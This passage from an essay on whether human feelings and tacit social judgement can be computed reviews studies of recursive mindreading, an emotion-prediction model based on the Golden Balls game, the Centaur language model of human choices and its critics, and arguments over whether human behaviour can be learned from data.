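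People seem able to follow much longer chains of mental states when someone spells them out. Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998), in *Theory-of-Mind Deficits and Causal Attributions*, told people short stories about complicated social situations and then asked questions such as "what did A think that B believed that C wanted?" Errors were uncommon up to the fourth level but jumped to around 60 per cent at the fifth. The same people did much better with long chains of ordinary causes, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the jump.

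O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) dispute that limit in *The Ease and Extent of Recursive Mindreading, Across Implicit and Explicit Tasks*. They argue that the earlier tests used seriously flawed methods. In their experiment, people saw a story acted out or heard it told, then picked which of two continuations fitted it. They could do this with at least seven levels of mindreading. Acted scenes seemed easier than narrated ones, so part of the difficulty in the earlier tests may have been untangling the sentences.

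Even seven levels would not make the count explode again, though, because a story's audience has only one chain to follow, and a chain with seven levels has seven links. The count explodes only for a mind that follows every chain at the table, and neither experiment asked anyone to do that.

### Predicting what a contestant will feel

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) combines recursion and feeling in one model. It uses the final round of the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk in front of an audience, usually promise to share the prize, and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never pays less than splitting, yet contestants split about half the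 time.

The model uses the two choices and the size of the prize to predict what observers will say Arthur feels, rather than what he actually feels, for 20 emotions from joy to contempt.

First the model infers Arthur's aims from his choice. He may care about money, about not ending up ahead of Bella and about not ending up behind her, each to some degree between 0 and 1. He also has some expectation of what Bella will do. The model calculates how likely Arthur would be to split under each combination of aims and expectations, then uses Bayes's rule to infer which combination he probably has.

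In a simplified example with invented numbers, the prize is 10, Arthur is 80 per cent sure that Bella will split, and he gives money a weight of 0.5 and falling behind a weight of 0.1. Splitting is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.8 to him. If he doesn't mind leaving Bella with nothing, stealing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. If he gives that inequality a weight of 0.5, it cancels the pleasure of the money and stealing is worth 0.

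People don't always take the better option, so the model sets the odds of splitting at e^1.8 to e^4 for the first Arthur and e^1.8 to e^0 for the second. The first splits about 10 per cent of the time and the second about 86 per cent. An observer who at first thought the two equally likely and then saw Arthur split should be about 90 per cent sure that he minds taking everything.

Arthur also cares, to varying degrees, about looking generous, fair or hard to exploit. This concern for reputation makes the reasoning recursive. To choose well, he has to work out what the viewers would infer about his aims from each choice, using the same backwards reasoning. The observer is therefore thinking about what Arthur thinks the viewers will think of him, which makes three levels. There are no further levels because the imagined viewers draw conclusions only about his first three aims.

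Next, the model turns the result into 19 numbers called appraisals. These measure how far the outcome satisfied each of Arthur's aims, how it compared with what he expected, and how things would have gone if he or Bella had chosen differently. Finally, the model calculates another weighted sum for each emotion and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. Houlihan and colleagues estimated those weights from the answers of 554 observers. Gratitude, for example, goes up when Bella could have left Arthur with nothing and chose not to.

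They then tested the model on 1,512 other observers, who judged 20 contestants from a photograph and a short description such as "software engineer at Google". Agreement is on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Version of the model | Agreement with observers |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 |
| No inference from Arthur's choice to his aims | 0.762 |
| Money only | 0.663 |

The money-only version largely failed to predict envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It even mispredicted joy. For a given prize, observers expected someone who split and took half to be about as joyful as someone who stole and took twice as much.

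Not all of the fall to 0.663 is due to the missing social aims, because that version also lacks any comparison with what might have happened. It uses only two numbers, the value of the money and how it compared with what Arthur expected. The full model was compared only with cut-down versions of itself. A plain table listing the usual emotions for each of the four possible outcomes, adjusted for the size of the prize, might have done well too. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that one could link emotions directly to choices and prizes, but object that this wouldn't explain why those features matter.

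Differences between contestants provide better evidence for the backwards reasoning. Given observers' ratings of what each contestant cared about, the full model partly predicted how that person's emotions would differ from an average contestant's (agreement of 0.439). The two reduced versions barely predicted these differences (0.089 and 0.116).

The observers may be wrong about Arthur. Nisbett and Wilson's readers also agreed about what had moved them, and they were mistaken. But at a dinner, what you think your friend feels is one of the inputs to your own feeling, whether or not you are right, and the model calculates that input.

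Houlihan and colleagues cite an earlier study of feelings that people really had, covering 6,000 events from their lives. A simple classifier relied on people's ratings of 25 appraisals to pick the emotion that the person had reported. It was right 51 per cent of the time, while blind guessing among the 14 possible emotions would be right about 7 per cent of the time.

Later work uses less tidy inputs. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) uses 100 videos of people playing a ten-round version of the game, with ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant each player seemed to feel. It examines how much weight to give a striking facial expression relative to knowledge of what has just happened. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) gives language models a written version of the game and asks them about one player's appraisals and emotions.

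### Knowing what to look at

When people make a single judgement about a situation that somebody has already described, the number of factors and levels now seems unlikely to explode. Weighted sums of a dozen or fewer factors approximate many of their judgements, people usually think only one or two steps ahead, and a model with three levels imitated well how observers predict guilt and envy. A defender of the list account could write all of this down, and a computer could run it instantly.

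But as with the happiness equation, people had chosen the factors beforehand. The questionnaire's designers chose the 11 scores, and the television producers limited the interaction to two choices and a prize. Houlihan and colleagues point out that every version of their model's first stage includes a hypothesis about which aims are at stake, and that the relevant features of most real encounters are harder to extract.

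Dawes thinks that people are good at picking out what matters and bad at combining it. A chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert, but knows which ones to look at. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw under a set of headings, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A weighted sum of the doctors' own entries did predict survival, but a doctor first had to look at the tissue and decide what to record.

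## Whether models trained on examples capture unstated judgement

People who can't say what they base their judgements on can still make them, and a program can learn from those judgements. It is given thousands of descriptions of evenings, along with how good or bad people found them, and it adjusts its numbers until its predictions match. This doesn't require anyone to state a rule. The program can also take the whole description as its input, including the song on the loudspeakers, so nobody has to choose the entries on the list.

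If this works, felt value would be computable, as the list account holds, but without a list. The sums that imitated clinical psychologists had 11 weights, each attached to a named score. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion. Running it is a formal computation, since every step is arithmetic, and it is feasible, at roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. But reading out the weights at one per second would take about 2,200 years, and a single weight is unlikely to stand for "my friend is disappointed". A model of this kind could predict everything people say about their evenings without reducing those evenings to pleasures, pains and social facts that anyone could name.

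### Choices from 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama on people's choices in psychology experiments and called the result Centaur. Their data came from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They rewrote the experiments as plain text. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then lists which one a participant picked each time and how many points it gave.

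They left Llama's original weights unchanged and added about 100 million new ones, 0.15 per cent of the original number. Over five days, training adjusted the new weights so that the model assigned higher probability to the responses people had given.

Before each choice, Centaur gives every option a probability. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person took, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. These scores are easier to read when converted back into probabilities, with e^−score:

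| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story around the task | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

For the top row, Binz and colleagues held back the data from a tenth of the participants in each experiment. The second row used a task from the training data, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. The third used a slot-machine-style task with three options. The training data included such tasks with two options or more than three, but not exactly three. Binz and colleagues also deliberately excluded all studies of logical reasoning from the training data.

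Centaur beat the specialised models on new people in all but one experiment, by a modest average of about seven percentage points. Its lead was larger with three options, but much of that was due to the rival model's poor performance, since random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some of the games by itself, feeding its own choices back in. With the slot machines, it earned about as much as people do and explored uncertain options about as often. In another test, it predicted people's responses in economic games 64 per cent of the time but an artificial player's responses only 35 per cent of the time, so it seems to have learned something specific to people.

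Most of the experiments were about learning and decisions, so we can learn little from Centaur about how anything felt. As the rats without dopamine showed, a model of choices may capture wanting rather than pleasure.

### What the predictions rest on

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu find that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Some people tend to repeat their previous choice and others tend to alternate, and a program can exploit these patterns without any information about what the choices are about.

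Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one, people saw a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches, then pressed one key to plant it or another to refuse. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from the text, replaced them with a false instruction always to answer J, or removed everything except the keys people had pressed. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it had only the keys.

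Liu and Ding's conclusion that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues seems too strong for two of the three changes. Without its instructions, the tree task still showed what each tree looked like, which key the person pressed, and what planting the tree would have earned, which is enough to work out most of the task. The false instruction misdescribed what the participants were doing, so a program meant to predict them should ignore it. The result with only the keys better supports their conclusion. Still, Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using the descriptions too.

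A model of feeling could score well by the same shortcut. Someone who has called the last nine dinners "fine" will probably call the tenth "fine", and a program can learn to predict this without any information about dinners.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't work the way a mind does. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested it and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The journalist Cathleen O'Grady (2025) reports that it recalls more digits than people can and reacts faster than they can. These failures are evidence against the claim that Centaur reproduces human thinking, which would require it to make the same mistakes as people and take as long as they do, but they are much weaker evidence against its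 predictions of which slot machine someone will pick.

Binz and colleagues offer some evidence that Centaur resembles people in more than behaviour. In brain scans of 94 people doing one of the tasks, Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. In scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher than Llama's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about inferring from Centaur's humanlike behaviour that it is a candidate theory of the mind.

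An article from Radboud University makes the objection by analogy with tide tables, which let people predict the tides long before they knew what caused them. The tables don't explain the tides, and that is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory. But a tide table is still useful to someone looking for an explanation, because it shows how much the explanation has to account for.

### Getting a readable rule back

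Binz and colleagues used Centaur in roughly this way. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts approved of each one. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices in words. One explanation it produced was that people count the approvals and follow the most accurate expert only to break a tie.

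As a formula, this rule fitted better than the three that the original researchers had considered, but much worse than Centaur. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, as with the BIC, it scored 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5. So Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. Here is one of them:

| Expert | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
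| Right 90% of the time | approves | |
| Right 80% of the time | | approves |
| Right 70% of the time | | approves |
| Right 60% of the time | approves | approves |

The rule picks B, which has three approvals to A's two, but the participant picked A, which the best expert had approved. Every choice the rule got wrong was like this, so Binz and colleagues replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new rule, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

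In this case, Centaur could predict little about people's choices that a short rule could not. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Binz and colleagues revised it after looking at the choices it had missed. They also started from an experiment with four named inputs, so they did not have to discover what people were looking at.

The happiness equation leaves some of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, and the method could still help show how much of that is noise. If a large model could predict part of it for new people, that part wouldn't be noise, and the cases it predicted correctly would be the place to look for missing entries. If it couldn't, the variation might be noise, or that model might just be unable to predict it.

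### Predicting feelings

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six general-purpose language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. A typical question briefly describes a situation and asks what the person in it most likely feels or how best to handle it. The models averaged 81 per cent correct, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the studies that introduced the tests.

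Such scores could be inflated if the models' training data contained the questions. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) list this problem among the faults of prominent benchmarks, and some of these emotion tests have been in print for years. Schlegel and colleagues also had one model write new questions, which people found about as difficult as the originals. This shows that the model could do more than repeat answers, but not how the models would have scored on questions that were new to them.

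A bigger problem is that someone had to decide which answers were right. For one of the five tests, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, the designers took the answers from a written appraisal theory. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers match the theory, which may or may not match how people feel. This gives the list account some support, because part of what the models had learned was already written down as a list.

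Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had earlier used people's own answers as the standard in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. They wrote 1,280 short scenarios and compared several models' answers with those of 567 people. The models gave the most common human answer about as often as individual people did, and sometimes more often.

A model can easily outscore people when the measure is how often they match the most common answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people think a character would feel disappointed and 40 per cent think she would feel relieved. A model that always answers "disappointed" matches the most common answer every time, while a randomly chosen person matches it 60 per cent of the time. The model would still be wrong about what 40 per cent of people think.

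Predicting a particular person's answers is much harder. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave language models extensive information about individual members of an American survey panel and asked them to answer as those people would. Over 19 studies, the correlation between the models' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2, and the models' answers varied less than the people's did. Most of the questions were not about emotion, but there is little reason to expect feelings to be easier to predict. Centaur's training data include little about who the participants were, so they don't help with this problem. Binz and colleagues want to add facts such as age, personality and income.

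They also acknowledge that their data are strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's responses about emotion reflected Western norms even when they wrote to it in other languages. That result is old for this field, and newer models may do better. But a model that has learned what most English-speaking writers expect people to feel could do very well on English tests and still misjudge how someone felt at a dinner in Osaka.

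### The cost of learning from cases

Predicting with a trained model takes little computation, but finding good weights for it may take a lot. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no feasible method could ever learn human-like behaviour from data. They claim the same for parts of human thinking, such as language and perception, so the argument would presumably also cover judging how an evening feels.

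They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions. She has an unlimited supply of perfect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They grant that human thinking is a computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists, and they even allow that program to be fast. Her only restriction is a limit on the length of the program she produces.

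Her program also only has to do slightly better than guessing. If there are 100 possible responses to a situation and people might give any of five, a random guess is right 5 per cent of the time. The program is even allowed to fail to beat that on most attempts. The required margin over guessing can shrink as descriptions of situations get longer, but no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of their length. For a description of 100 symbols, a margin of one part in 10,000 would be enough.

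The proof uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable:

1. You receive strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to find out which.
2. Suppose there were a feasible method for learning human behaviour. Run it several times on these strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
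3. Test the best resulting program on new strings. If it beats a coin, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
4. You have now solved an intractable problem in a feasible number of steps. That is a contradiction, so the learning method can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, not on Hirahara's strings, which have nothing to do with people. The full proof avoids this gap by requiring a method that works on any examples, but then it is about learning in general rather than learning human behaviour. Computer scientists have long known that some functions that are quick to compute can't be learned from examples, such as those that encrypt messages.

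Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that programs can learn. If you replace "human behaviour" with "whether a picture is lighter or darker than medium grey", the same steps show that no program can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones. The salad bar example had the same weakness. The work required grows explosively only if the examples have no structure, and human behaviour has plenty of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

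This seems to refute the proof but not its conclusion, since Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable. Settling the question mathematically would require an exact description of how human behaviour is distributed, which nobody can give.

The evidence from actual models is mixed. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that models will look human in easy tests and fail strict ones, and Centaur's excellent memory for digits fits this prediction. But they also infer that such models won't do even slightly better than chance, and Centaur does on new people. They could answer that experiments with two slot machines are very simple, and that the computation required becomes astronomical only in much bigger situations, such as dinner with a friend.

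Children are a better reason for optimism, because they learn which remarks are kind and which are embarrassing from a limited number of cases, most of them without any stated rule. Perhaps they can do this only because they are born expecting the right sorts of pattern. If so, a program could succeed if engineers built in similar assumptions, which they call its inductive bias. Guerzhoy's example is image recognition, where programs learned much more easily once engineers had built in assumptions that suit natural pictures, but nobody knows which assumptions would suit social life.

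*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts objections to language models by whether they imply that a task is uncomputable, intractable or impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. A surprising number are about learning, including some that sound like stronger claims. The argument from tacit judgement is probably one of these. Its defenders can't show that an unstated judgement is uncomputable, but they can still doubt that anyone will collect enough examples of it.

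### Customs that change

The social kind of tacit knowledge that Collins describes keeps changing, so even a model that had learned every past custom might fail next year. Landgrebe and Smith make a general argument from this sort of difficulty. They say that people act in environments that are not ergodic, where, roughly, even a very long record of the past doesn't give reliable odds for the future. They conclude that no one will ever build a model that behaves intelligently in such environments.

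That holds a model to a higher standard than a person. Nobody foresaw exactly when putting a phone on the table would stop being rude. People noticed how others behaved and adjusted, often after some embarrassment. A model would match them if it adjusted about as quickly.

No published study seems to have tested whether language models can do this for what is embarrassing or kind. A test would need people to rate the same few hundred acts from 0 to 100 twice, say two years apart. A model trained only on text written up to the first survey would then predict the ratings in the second.

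Researchers would have to check whether the model predicted the changes in the ratings, because scoring it on the new ratings themselves would be misleading. Suppose the acts' first ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the changes over two years have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to the first ratings. The first ratings then account for 625/650, or 96 per cent, of the variation in the new ones, so a model that assumed customs never change would score very well.

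They should also test the model again after giving it a few hundred recent messages in which people mention such acts in passing. If its predictions of the changes improved, it would be learning customs somewhat as a newcomer does. To make the comparison fair, they should test people who had spent the two years abroad and then read the same messages.

The acts should include some whose meaning changed without anyone arguing about it. People write a lot about manners when they disagree over them, so a model could learn about disputed changes from the complaints. When a custom disappears quietly, the main written evidence may be that people stopped apologising for breaking it.
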